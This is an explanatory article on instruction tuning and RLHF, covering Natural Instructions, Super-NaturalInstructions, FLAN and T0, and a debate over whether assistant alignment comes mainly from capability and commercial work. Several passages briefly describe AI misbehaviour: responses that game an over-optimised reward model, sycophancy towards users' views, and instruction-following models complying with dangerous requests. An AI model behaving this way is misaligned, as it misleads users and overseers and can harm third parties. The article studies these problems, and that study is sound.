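# Instruction tuning and the origins of aligned behaviour in AI assistants

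## What instruction tuning is and what the dispute is about

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow written instructions. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. The model then also follows many instructions that were not in the examples. Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, did much of the early work, around 2021. They mostly wanted to make models more useful. Almost the same procedure is now an early stage in the training of assistants such as ChatGPT.

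That overlap has led to a dispute about AI safety. If research on making models useful produced the technique that makes assistants behave well, perhaps progress on alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people want) comes mainly from ordinary work on capabilities and from companies' wish to sell good products. Critics answer that getting a chatbot to behave well is the easy part of alignment, and that success at it is little evidence about the harder problems.

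### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is first trained on a large body of text, most of it from the web. At each point in a document, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

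*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives two examples of how such a model responds to a request. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences," the model outputs "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continues the sentence in English by having the dog cross the road.

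Another exercise is a reasonable prediction for the next line, because a sentence like the moon-landing request could easily appear in a list of exercises on the web. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, the company's base model, was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page.

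The model also has the knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

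Base models sometimes answer questions. The paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports that GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code roughly half the time and could do many other tasks when prompted carefully. The paper attributes this unreliability to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", and a model can get very good at prediction without reliably following instructions.

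### Fine-tuning, SFT and RLHF

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. The parameters start from their pretrained values and usually change only a little. According to Lambert, the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at a thirtieth of that, 1 × 10⁻⁵, in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also take far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised fine-tuning of the largest GPT-3, compared with 3,640 for the original pretraining. The dataset could hold legal contracts, to adapt the model to a field, or labelled film reviews, to teach it a single task. Multitask fine-tuning uses many tasks at once, with or without written instructions.

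Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce example responses. Instruction tuning is SFT in which every example pairs a written instruction $x$ with a good response $y$. If the response consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so as to maximize the log-probability of the response given the instruction:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

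added up over all the examples. This is the pretraining objective again with different data and, as Lambert explains, one technical change: developers leave the tokens of the instruction out of the sum, so the model learns to produce responses and gets no credit for predicting what users type.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the instruction is to translate "the small dog" into French, and the response is "le petit chien" followed by an end marker. The base model gives "le" a probability of 0.02, because English text is usually followed by more English. It then gives "petit" 0.5, "chien" 0.8 and the end marker 0.1. The whole response has a probability of 0.0008 and a log-probability of about −7.1. Suppose training raises the four probabilities to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The response now has a probability of about 0.45 and a log-probability of about −0.8. Nearly all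 of the gain comes from starting the answer and ending it, because the base model could already mostly produce the French once it had started.

Researchers disagree about how closely real instruction tuning resembles this. The outward change in behaviour is easy to observe at small scale, and Lambert provides a script for doing so with a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

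SFT raises the probability of whatever responses the dataset contains, and its formula has no term for truth or safety. A dataset without refusals therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to refuse anything. The claim that "instruction tuning" made an assistant behave well is unclear unless it specifies which examples were used.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually follows SFT. People compare several of the model's responses to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, which takes less skill than writing a good response themselves. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin about whether garlic helps with colds, the labeller preferred an answer saying that it can help but may make you stink to one calling it perhaps among the best natural antibiotics. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response, and reinforcement learning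 then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher.

Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents* that SFT teaches models how to respond, "but not which responses are better than others." RLHF does teach this, and Lambert points out that it also shows the model what to avoid, which SFT on good examples cannot do. However, RLHF costs more, and the reward model only approximates what people want. If developers optimise for the reward score too far, they get responses that score well but that people don't like.

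### Two senses of alignment

People who argue about whether assistants are aligned often mean different things by "aligned". Behavioural alignment means that a system acts as its users and developers want in tested situations, whatever the inner cause. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar notion. They wanted models that act as the user intends, and they judged success mainly by asking people to rate outputs. They acknowledged that their models were aligned to the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, a much narrower standard than "human values".

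The usual standard for this kind of alignment comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects an ill-informed request (their example is someone who wants to build a website in assembly language). An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses dangerous requests, such as help with building a bomb, even when the person asking has disguised the purpose.

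Askell and colleagues conceded that, on some definitions, helpfulness and harmlessness are the same criterion and honesty follows from it. They kept three criteria because it is practical to watch for each kind of failure. The distinction matters more in the dispute about instruction tuning because a method can produce one of these qualities while damaging another. The moon-landing request tests very little besides helpfulness. In the bomb request, helping one person could harm others, and a model that has learned only to follow instructions will wrongly comply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) warned that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse.

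Some of the criteria are also harder to measure than others. Honesty in the full sense means that a model's statements match its beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues had no way to read a model's beliefs, so they checked whether its statements were true. For harm, they first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or was suitable for a customer assistant. Harmlessness scores in this literature therefore often measure a proxy for harm.

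High-stakes alignment means that a capable system stays safe when it could do serious harm and people have trouble checking its work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of the whole field as preventing harm, "especially catastrophic harms through highly capable systems." With a chatbot, developers can look at the bad answers, write better examples and train again, and no single mistake does much harm in the meantime. This approach fails if one action does irreversible damage, or if nobody can tell that the work is bad. For example, if a system maintains a power grid's software and writes more code than the engineers can read, they can't tell from test results alone whether it passes every test because it is safe or because no test covers the case that matters.

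Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that practice on current models gives researchers feedback that theory cannot, and that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. Askell and colleagues also worried that aligning extremely capable AI will be qualitatively different, but thought the best starting point was an aligned baseline at current capability levels. They had not chosen the HHH criteria with security in mind, and said that preventing harm from an imperfectly aligned system would take further work.

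Confusing the two senses also causes problems. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, worried that if companies present very inoffensive chatbots as great successes of alignment, people who find those chatbots annoying will turn against alignment altogether. Stephen Casper, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed but objected to treating work on existential safety as separate from work on nearer-term problems. His objection has some merit, because two different properties can still share methods. Whether these two do is partly an empirical question.

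### Three versions of the claim

The claim that alignment progress comes mainly from capability work and commercial incentives can mean at least three things, and a person can accept one and reject the others without contradiction.

The historical version of the claim is that research aimed at useful models produced the methods that now align assistants. The evidence for or against it is who did the work and when, what purpose they stated, whose results they built on, and who paid. This evidence is mixed, because one project could both serve a safety agenda and fix a product. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in a product, but the same announcement cites FLAN and T0 as related work. Those two models came out of instruction tuning on academic NLP tasks. Fortune (2022), covering the release, described alignment as a problem OpenAI had with its sole commercial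 product, because customers struggled to get the text they wanted out of GPT-3.

Stated motives don't establish counterfactual impact, or what a piece of work changed compared with what would have happened without it. If safety researchers invented a method that product engineers would have found six months later, the safety researchers deserve the credit but made only a small difference. Dates of independent discoveries help in estimating this impact, as do cases where engineers had the means and an obvious commercial reason to build something but did not.

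The causal version is that these methods produce most of assistants' good behaviour. To help test this, researchers can train copies of one base model with and without a given stage or kind of example, then measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately. The 2023 slogan "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" amounts to a strong form of this version. Lambert, who records the slogan, thinks the evidence is plainly against it.

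Some aligned behaviour may come from the base model rather than from SFT or RLHF. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that is associated with acting as an assistant. When the corresponding base models were pushed along that direction and completed sentences about their own purpose and character, they tended to write in the voice of helpful human types. The paper infers that the assistant character mainly inherits from helpful and harmless personas already in the base model, and that training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The study covers only two models and does not measure how much training is needed to make such a persona reliable. Still, it suggests that researchers who compare a tuned model with its base model could easily credit instruction tuning with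 creating a persona when it mostly selects an existing one.

The comparison has also become harder to run cleanly with recent base models, so older ones make better controls. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that recent base models, including Llama, may have been trained on the output of other language models, which would include many assistant responses. *FineInstructions* (2026) did something similar deliberately, turning ordinary pretraining documents into pairs of instructions and answers and pretraining models on them. The larger of its two datasets contains about 300 billion tokens. The resulting models count as base models because they have only been pretrained, but that pretraining already taught them to answer instructions.

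The predictive version is that capability work and commercial demand will supply whatever alignment is still missing, including the high-stakes kind. No result available today can settle this, but some would make it more or less believable, such as the size of the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model aligned. If the tax is negative, the safer model is also the better product, so companies have a strong reason to make their models safe. If it is large, they may not, and OpenAI observed that alignment techniques are less likely to catch on if they make models worse at tasks people care about. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists low willingness to accept such a tax among the failures that could defeat several safety techniques at once.

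It also matters whether customers can see an assistant's flaws. Anyone notices when an assistant answers a translation request with more English. Fewer people notice sycophancy, an assistant's habit of bending its answers towards the user's stated view, and some may like it. Customers cannot see a flaw in work that no human can check. The forecast would gain support if companies turned out to have paid for safety properties that brought them no sales, or if methods that work on today's assistants kept working on tasks that human judges can no longer evaluate. It would lose support if the behaviours that lag behind were regularly the ones customers cannot observe.

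## Multitask NLP research and Natural Instructions

Instruction tuning grew out of older machine learning research on whether a model gets better at one task by learning others at the same time. This idea is called multitask learning, and later papers usually cite Rich Caruana's 1997 overview of it. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, describe the aim as "mutual benefit" between tasks. A network that can tell nouns from verbs, for example, can more easily learn to find the names of companies. If the tasks have little in common, they may pull the shared parameters in different directions, which makes the network worse at each one.

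A network can share between tasks only what those tasks have in common, so much of the progress between 2008 and 2020 came from finding formats that fitted more tasks. Researchers eventually settled on ordinary written text.

### From separate outputs to text

Collobert and Weston, at NEC's American laboratory, trained a network on six language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and working out who did what to whom in a sentence. At each training step, they picked a task, drew a random example from it and adjusted the network. The tasks shared a table of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), but each task had its own later layers, ending in one output per label. Joint training improved the results, but such a network can't perform a seventh task until someone adds new layers and labels data to train them.

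In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) at Salesforce got rid of the separate outputs. They recast ten tasks as question answering, so that every example consisted of a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question asked for the translation from English to German and the context was the English sentence. Because the question described the task in plain English, they hoped that a model could handle new tasks through new descriptions. They had some evidence for this, as their model had learned to judge film reviews and, without further training, classified Amazon and Yelp reviews with 82.1% and 80.8% accuracy. It lost little accuracy when the question offered "happy" and "angry" instead of "positive" and "negative". However, these tasks closely resembled one it already knew, and joint training lowered the translation score from 25.5, for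 a model trained on translation alone, to 13.7 for the best joint model.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2019) also dropped the question-and-context structure in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. To translate a sentence, it is given "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to output "Das ist gut." To classify a pair of sentences, it outputs the name of the category. The prefix looks like an instruction but worked more like a label. Raffel and colleagues found that its exact wording had little effect, which makes sense if the model sees many training examples with each prefix. Training on all the tasks at once also did slightly worse on most of them than fine-tuning a separate copy for each. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding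 tests, training on all the tasks together scored 67.3 and separate fine-tuning scored 71.4.

Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) found in *UnifiedQA* that multitask training worked better when the tasks were more alike. The group, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, fine-tuned T5 on eight question-answering datasets in four formats: copying an answer from a passage, writing one freely, choosing from a list, and answering yes or no. They used no prefixes, so the model had to infer from the question what kind of answer to give. On 12 unseen datasets, it averaged 60.7, compared with 45.8 for the best model trained on a single format.

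However, all 12 datasets used formats the model had seen in training. When Khashabi and colleagues removed the only yes/no dataset from the training mix, the model's score on that dataset fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model probably wasn't answering yes or no at all. Its input included no explanation of what an unfamiliar kind of task required.

### Instructions written for crowdworkers

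Written explanations of many NLP tasks already existed, because many NLP datasets come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online and need written instructions. In April 2021, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, a group that included two of the people behind UnifiedQA, collected the instructions for nine datasets and gave them to language models. *Natural-Instructions* (Mishra et al., 2021) broke each set of instructions into its smallest steps. If workers had to write a question about a passage and then answer it, those became two tasks. This produced 61 tasks, with 193,000 instances (pairs of an input and an expected output) in the final version of the dataset. FLAN and T0 followed within months, and Mishra and colleagues treat them as concurrent work, which matters when assigning credit.

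In 2020, Avia Efrat and Omer Levy gave language models instructions written for crowdworkers, and the models failed to follow them. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the instructions were too long and messy for a model, so they rewrote each one by hand to fit a common schema, which took 6 to 34 hours per task. The average length fell from about 2,500 tokens to 950. On one task from MC-TACO, a dataset about common-sense knowledge of time, GPT-3 scored 5.0 with the raw instructions and 42.6 with the rewritten ones.

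Another MC-TACO task asks for questions about how long events last. In the schema, its main fields look like this:

| Field | Content for the event-duration task |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a question about how long an event lasts, based on a given sentence. Brushing teeth, for example, usually takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | The question may have more than one correct answer. |
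| Things to avoid | Questions whose answer appears in the sentence. |
| Positive example | For "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired", a good output is "How long did Jack play basketball?" |
| Negative example | For "He spent two hours on his homework", a bad output is "How long did he do his homework?" |
| Prompt | Ask a question about event duration based on the sentence. |

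Each example also comes with a reason why it is good or bad. The homework question, for instance, is bad because the sentence already gives the answer. The model reads all these fields as one text, followed by a new input, such as "Still, Preetam vows to marry Nandini if she meets him again." The expected output for this input is "How long had they known each other?"

### Generalizing to unseen tasks

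In ordinary supervised learning, a model $M$ learns to map an input $x$ to an output $y$, or $M(x) = y$. The task itself appears nowhere in the input. This is fine for a model with one job, but the sentence about Preetam could be something to translate, to check for grammar or to write a question about. Mishra and colleagues added the instruction $I_t$ for task $t$ to the input:

$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

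They then divided the tasks into a set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{seen}}$ for training and a set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{unseen}}$ for testing, with no task in both. Cross-task generalization is the ability to produce the right $y$ for tasks in $\mathcal{T}_{\text{unseen}}$ after training only on tasks in $\mathcal{T}_{\text{seen}}$. At test time, the model has to learn what the task is from $I_t$. Because $I_t$ can contain worked examples, a test with the full schema isn't strictly zero-shot.

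The test is harder when the unseen tasks are less like the seen ones. MC-TACO supplied five question-writing tasks, on topics such as duration, frequency and order, and a random split could put four in training and the fifth in the test. Mishra and colleagues therefore used stricter splits alongside a random one, holding out a whole category of tasks (all question writing, for example), every task from one dataset, or a single task.

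"Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions" fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, and scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a response matches the wording of a reference answer, on a scale up to 100. On unseen tasks, BART scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions and 32 with them. The paper calls this a "19%" gain, but it is a gain of 19 points. Models trained on examples of the test tasks themselves scored 66, an estimate of the upper bound. Instructions therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between 13 and 66.

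The baseline of 13 is weak, since a model without instructions often can't tell which task to do. An earlier version of the experiment, with 620,000 instances and a different split, gives a better idea of which parts of the instructions helped. BART scored 17 with no instructions, 22 with the one-line prompt, 27 with the prompt and definition, 26 with positive examples alone and 28 with everything. A definition and a few good examples were about equally useful, and the warnings and bad examples added almost nothing.

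Mishra and colleagues prompted GPT-3 without fine-tuning it, and found that negative examples in the instructions hurt its performance. On three tasks that they studied closely, its average score rose from 18 to 23 when they deleted these examples. They suggest that GPT-3 could easily copy the pattern of a positive example, while learning from a negative one required more understanding. GPT-3 also had trouble stopping, and added redundant material to 87% to 100% of its responses in samples of 30 from each of three tasks. The fine-tuned BART, more than a thousand times smaller, had learned to answer briefly and never did this, though it made many other mistakes, including vague or invalid questions.

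### Super-NaturalInstructions and Tk-Instruct

A year later, many of the same researchers built a larger collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). They put out a public call for tasks, and 88 people contributed, some of them students doing a class project at Arizona State University. The collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about 5 million instances. Other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions.

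To train Tk-Instruct, Wang and colleagues started from the 11-billion-parameter T5 and fine-tuned it on 757 English tasks. Each training input consisted of the task's definition, two positive examples and a new instance, and the model learned to produce the expected output. The test used 119 English tasks from categories kept out of training. They also removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. The scores on the test tasks were:

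| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of an example in the instruction | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks (estimated upper bound) | 11 billion | 74.3 |

The increase from 30.2 to 62.0 is the most informative result because the two models are of the same family and size, and only one was instruction-tuned. Plain T5 scored only slightly higher than a rule that copies an answer from the prompt.

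Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points, which is impressive for a model one-sixteenth the size, but the test favoured Tk-Instruct. It had trained on hundreds of tasks in the same layout as the test, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, InstructGPT had not. The layout seems to matter a lot. T0 is also a fine-tuned T5 of the same size, yet it barely beat the untuned version, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because it was trained on a different style of prompt. However, OpenAI had not released InstructGPT's training data, which may have included some of the test tasks.

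ROUGE-L also favours a model that has learned to give the short, exact answers in NLP datasets. On the 35 non-English test tasks, InstructGPT scored 52.8, while copying an example's output scored 50.3. Human judges did confirm the overall ranking, and rated Tk-Instruct's response at least as good as the reference answer 77% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that Tk-Instruct was better at this kind of exercise, but much weaker evidence about the open-ended requests that people bring to an assistant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lean towards short responses.

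Super-NaturalInstructions also found that collecting new tasks was more useful than collecting many instances of each one. Performance stopped improving after about 64 instances per task but kept rising as tasks were added. More variety in the tasks could also partly make up for a smaller model. A smaller T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 scored by a three-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks.

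### Who paid for the work, and why

Mishra and colleagues began with a goal that the computer scientist John McCarthy set out around 1960, a machine that takes instructions and acts on them. They objected that existing models trained for one task couldn't do another, which limited their practical use. Wang and colleagues wanted "more general-purpose NLP models" and public data to study them with, because the companies behind the leading models had released so little.

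The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Office of Naval Research helped fund both projects, and the National Science Foundation and the Paul G. Allen Foundation also supported the first. This fits the claim that work on useful models produced instruction tuning, but it fits the part about commercial incentives less well, since the researchers were mostly at universities and a non-profit and had no product to sell. They did depend on companies for the models. T5 came from Google, and OpenAI gave Mishra and colleagues academic access to GPT-3.

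Safety and alignment are not stated aims of either project. The closest Natural Instructions comes is a task in which the model judges whether a passage is inappropriate, taken from a dataset whose makers wanted workers to skip offensive texts. This trains the model to label such passages, not to decline to write them.

The origin of the data helps explain the gap. Instructions for crowdworkers spell out what a stranger could get wrong about the job, such as how long a sentence should be or which words to avoid. They can leave out most of what a decent adult already knows, such as not to help someone build a bomb. Eight of the 61 tasks also ask for incorrect answers, which dataset builders need as the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Supplying them on request isn't deceitful, but a model trained on these tasks learns to write true or false answers depending on the instruction.

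## FLAN and T0

The Natural Instructions experiments used a model with 140 million parameters. Five months later, in September 2021, a team at Google Research tried a similar idea on a model about a thousand times larger and called the result FLAN. In October, BigScience, an open collaboration, released T0, a much smaller model trained on instructions that volunteers had written. Both projects found that training on many tasks phrased as instructions can make a model better at kinds of task it hasn't seen. Their results differed on how large the model has to be and how much varied wording helps. In other experiments, models of this kind often did the expected task even when the instruction specified a different one.

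### How Google built FLAN

GPT-3 could do many tasks if its prompt contained a few worked examples, but it often did much worse when given only a request (zero-shot). To get good results, people wrote prompts that resembled web text, such as a test with an answer key, so that the right answer was the natural continuation. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wanted a large model to respond to the kind of instruction one would give a person, partly so that people without technical training could use it. They called their method instruction tuning and the model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

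The FLAN paper converted 62 public datasets into instructions, because writing new tasks would have taken a lot of work. It sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. Another type, natural language inference (NLI), comes up repeatedly in this research. In NLI, the model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first. In one example, the first sentence is "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson" and the second is "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties."

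For each dataset, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates, or instructions with gaps for the data. In one NLI template, the model sees two sentences and has to say whether the first entails the second. T5's prompt for the same example had only labels for the sentences and a two-letter dataset code that would mean nothing to a model that hadn't trained on that dataset. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task. With film reviews, for example, the model had to write a review instead of judging one.

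For classification tasks, FLAN's prompts end with an options suffix, the word OPTIONS followed by a list of the allowed answers, to indicate which words the model should use. A common way to get a yes-or-no answer from a language model is to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but without the suffix this can miss agreement expressed in other words. In an invented example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.25, "correct" 0.20, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.30. The comparison selects "no", even though agreement has a total probability of 0.60.

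Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on kinds of tasks it hadn't seen by leaving whole task clusters out of training. To test it on NLI, they left out every NLI dataset and also the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to NLI. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the results for "FLAN" come from several models with slightly different training data.

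The datasets varied greatly in size, and the largest could have swamped the rest. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each, then applied a rule from the T5 project that stops a dataset from gaining any more weight once it has 3,000 examples. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, the probability that a training example comes from it is

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, 3000)}$$

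Suppose there are three datasets, with 500, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. Their weights are 500, 3,000 and 3,000, for a total of 6,500, so the datasets get about 8%, 46% and 46% of the draws. Without the limit of 3,000, they would get about 1%, 25% and 74%. With the limit, each example in the smallest dataset appears in training ten times as often as each example in the largest.

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model trained to predict text from web pages, computer code, dialogues and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. The total was roughly 250 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining data. The run took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

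### What FLAN gained

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, though it had fewer parameters (137 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion). This count uses the template that did best on a small labelled sample of each dataset, so the test is not quite zero-shot. FLAN often did well without this selection. On RTE, an NLI dataset, it averaged 78.3% across its templates, compared with 63.5% for GPT-3.

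GPT-3 had different pretraining data, so a comparison with LaMDA-PT is better for isolating what instruction tuning did. These are some of the results that Wei and colleagues report, with FLAN's scores averaged over templates:

| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
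| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2, % correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC, % correct) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| Choosing the ending of a story (StoryCloze, % correct) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On the first three tests, FLAN did about as well from an instruction alone as the base model did with up to ten worked examples. The base model could evidently already translate, judge reviews and answer trivia questions, and instruction tuning mainly removed the need to show it what to do. This can't fully explain the last two tests, where FLAN did better even when the base model had examples. The base model was at some disadvantage, since OpenAI had optimised its prompts for GPT-3. But it would have done worse with FLAN's instructions, because it scored near zero with them on most tasks that required writing text.

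Wei and colleagues then varied the training data. They held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as they added clusters, with no sign of levelling off at seven, although adding the sentiment analysis cluster made almost no difference. More datasets within each cluster also helped, but ten templates per dataset were hardly better than one. This surprised them, because they had written ten so that the model wouldn't depend on a particular wording.

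Another experiment tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks would have been enough. With instructions, FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters. A version trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" followed by its French translation, averaged 37.3. This comparison is somewhat unfair because that version had never seen an instruction before the test. A third version was trained on inputs labelled with the name of the task and dataset, and it averaged 47.0 when the test used the same kind of label. Its gap of about 8 points with FLAN is a better estimate of how much full-sentence instructions help compared with labels.

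Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already looked like text prediction. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which asked the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Its average score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely next event in a scene, and from 68.3 to 67.3 on Winogrande, a test of pronoun reference. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the one the base model was trained on. FLAN also failed at some simple requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

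### T0 and its public prompt collection

BigScience was a year-long project to study large language models in public, outside the big technology companies. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started it, and about 600 people took part. One of its working groups produced T0, which Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They suspected that GPT-3 could do unseen tasks partly because its pretraining text happened to contain tasks, such as web pages listing trivia questions and answers. If so, deliberately training a much smaller model on tasks might give it the same ability. They also wanted a model that was less sensitive to how people phrased their requests.

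To get varied phrasing, the T0 team built a tool for writing prompt templates and invited other researchers to use it. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt, and beyond that the team encouraged creativity. For a dataset of question pairs from Quora, one contributor wrote as a site administrator who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. The resulting Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared.

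Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on 39 of these datasets, with about eight prompts each. Like Tk-Instruct, it started from the 11-billion-parameter T5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the whole input, and the decoder writes the response. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT have only a decoder, which handles the input and the response as one stream of text. T5 had learned mostly by filling in missing pieces of text, so Sanh and colleagues used a version with additional training on ordinary text prediction.

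Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task from T0's training: NLI, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They tested a single model on all four. They kept paraphrase detection in training, whereas Wei and colleagues had removed it before testing FLAN on NLI. One member of the T0 team had checked two NLI datasets by hand and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. The team also trained a variant called T0++ on 55 datasets, still without any NLI.

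T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison used T0's median score across prompts, whereas GPT-3's developers had published a score for only one prompt per dataset. GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the prompt. On RTE, where guessing would score about 50%, Sanh and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the published prompt and a median of 53.0% with nine others. T0's median was 81.2%.

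GPT-3 outperformed T0 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, where FLAN had also done poorly. Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts to test the suggestion that they are redundant in such tasks. T0's score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% on HellaSwag but barely changed on Winogrande, so redundant instructions explain at most one of the two failures.

They also trained versions of T0 with fewer prompts per dataset. Averaging their median scores over the 11 held-out datasets gives:

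| Training | Average of the medians |
|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 43.2 |
| One prompt per dataset | 57.3 |
| 5.7 prompts per dataset, all for the original task | 60.0 |
| 8.0 prompts per dataset, including reversed tasks (T0) | 62.5 |

Training on a single prompt per dataset accounts for about 14 of the 19 points that T0 gained. Adding more prompts gave a smaller but useful improvement and, on most datasets, made scores vary less between test wordings.

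The evidence on adding more datasets is less consistent. Sanh and colleagues write that going from 39 to 49 training datasets raised the median on all five NLI tests, but their full results show a fall on three of them, including RTE, which dropped from 81.2% to 65.0%. T0++, trained on 55 datasets, beat T0 on all five.

### Why small models improved in one study and got worse in the other

Instruction tuning clearly helped Google's models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but it made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse at held-out tasks. This pattern did not hold for T0, which improved greatly at 11 billion parameters and improved on some tasks at 3 billion. The smaller T0 scored 85.1% on choosing the ending of a story and 74.9% on choosing a likely cause or effect, both tests where guessing gives 50%. It did about as well as guessing on HellaSwag, Winogrande,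 the word-meaning test and the three rounds of ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset.

Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. Capacity can't be the only reason, because the 3-billion-parameter T0 improved after training on a similar number of datasets, even though it had less than half the parameters of the largest Google model that got worse.

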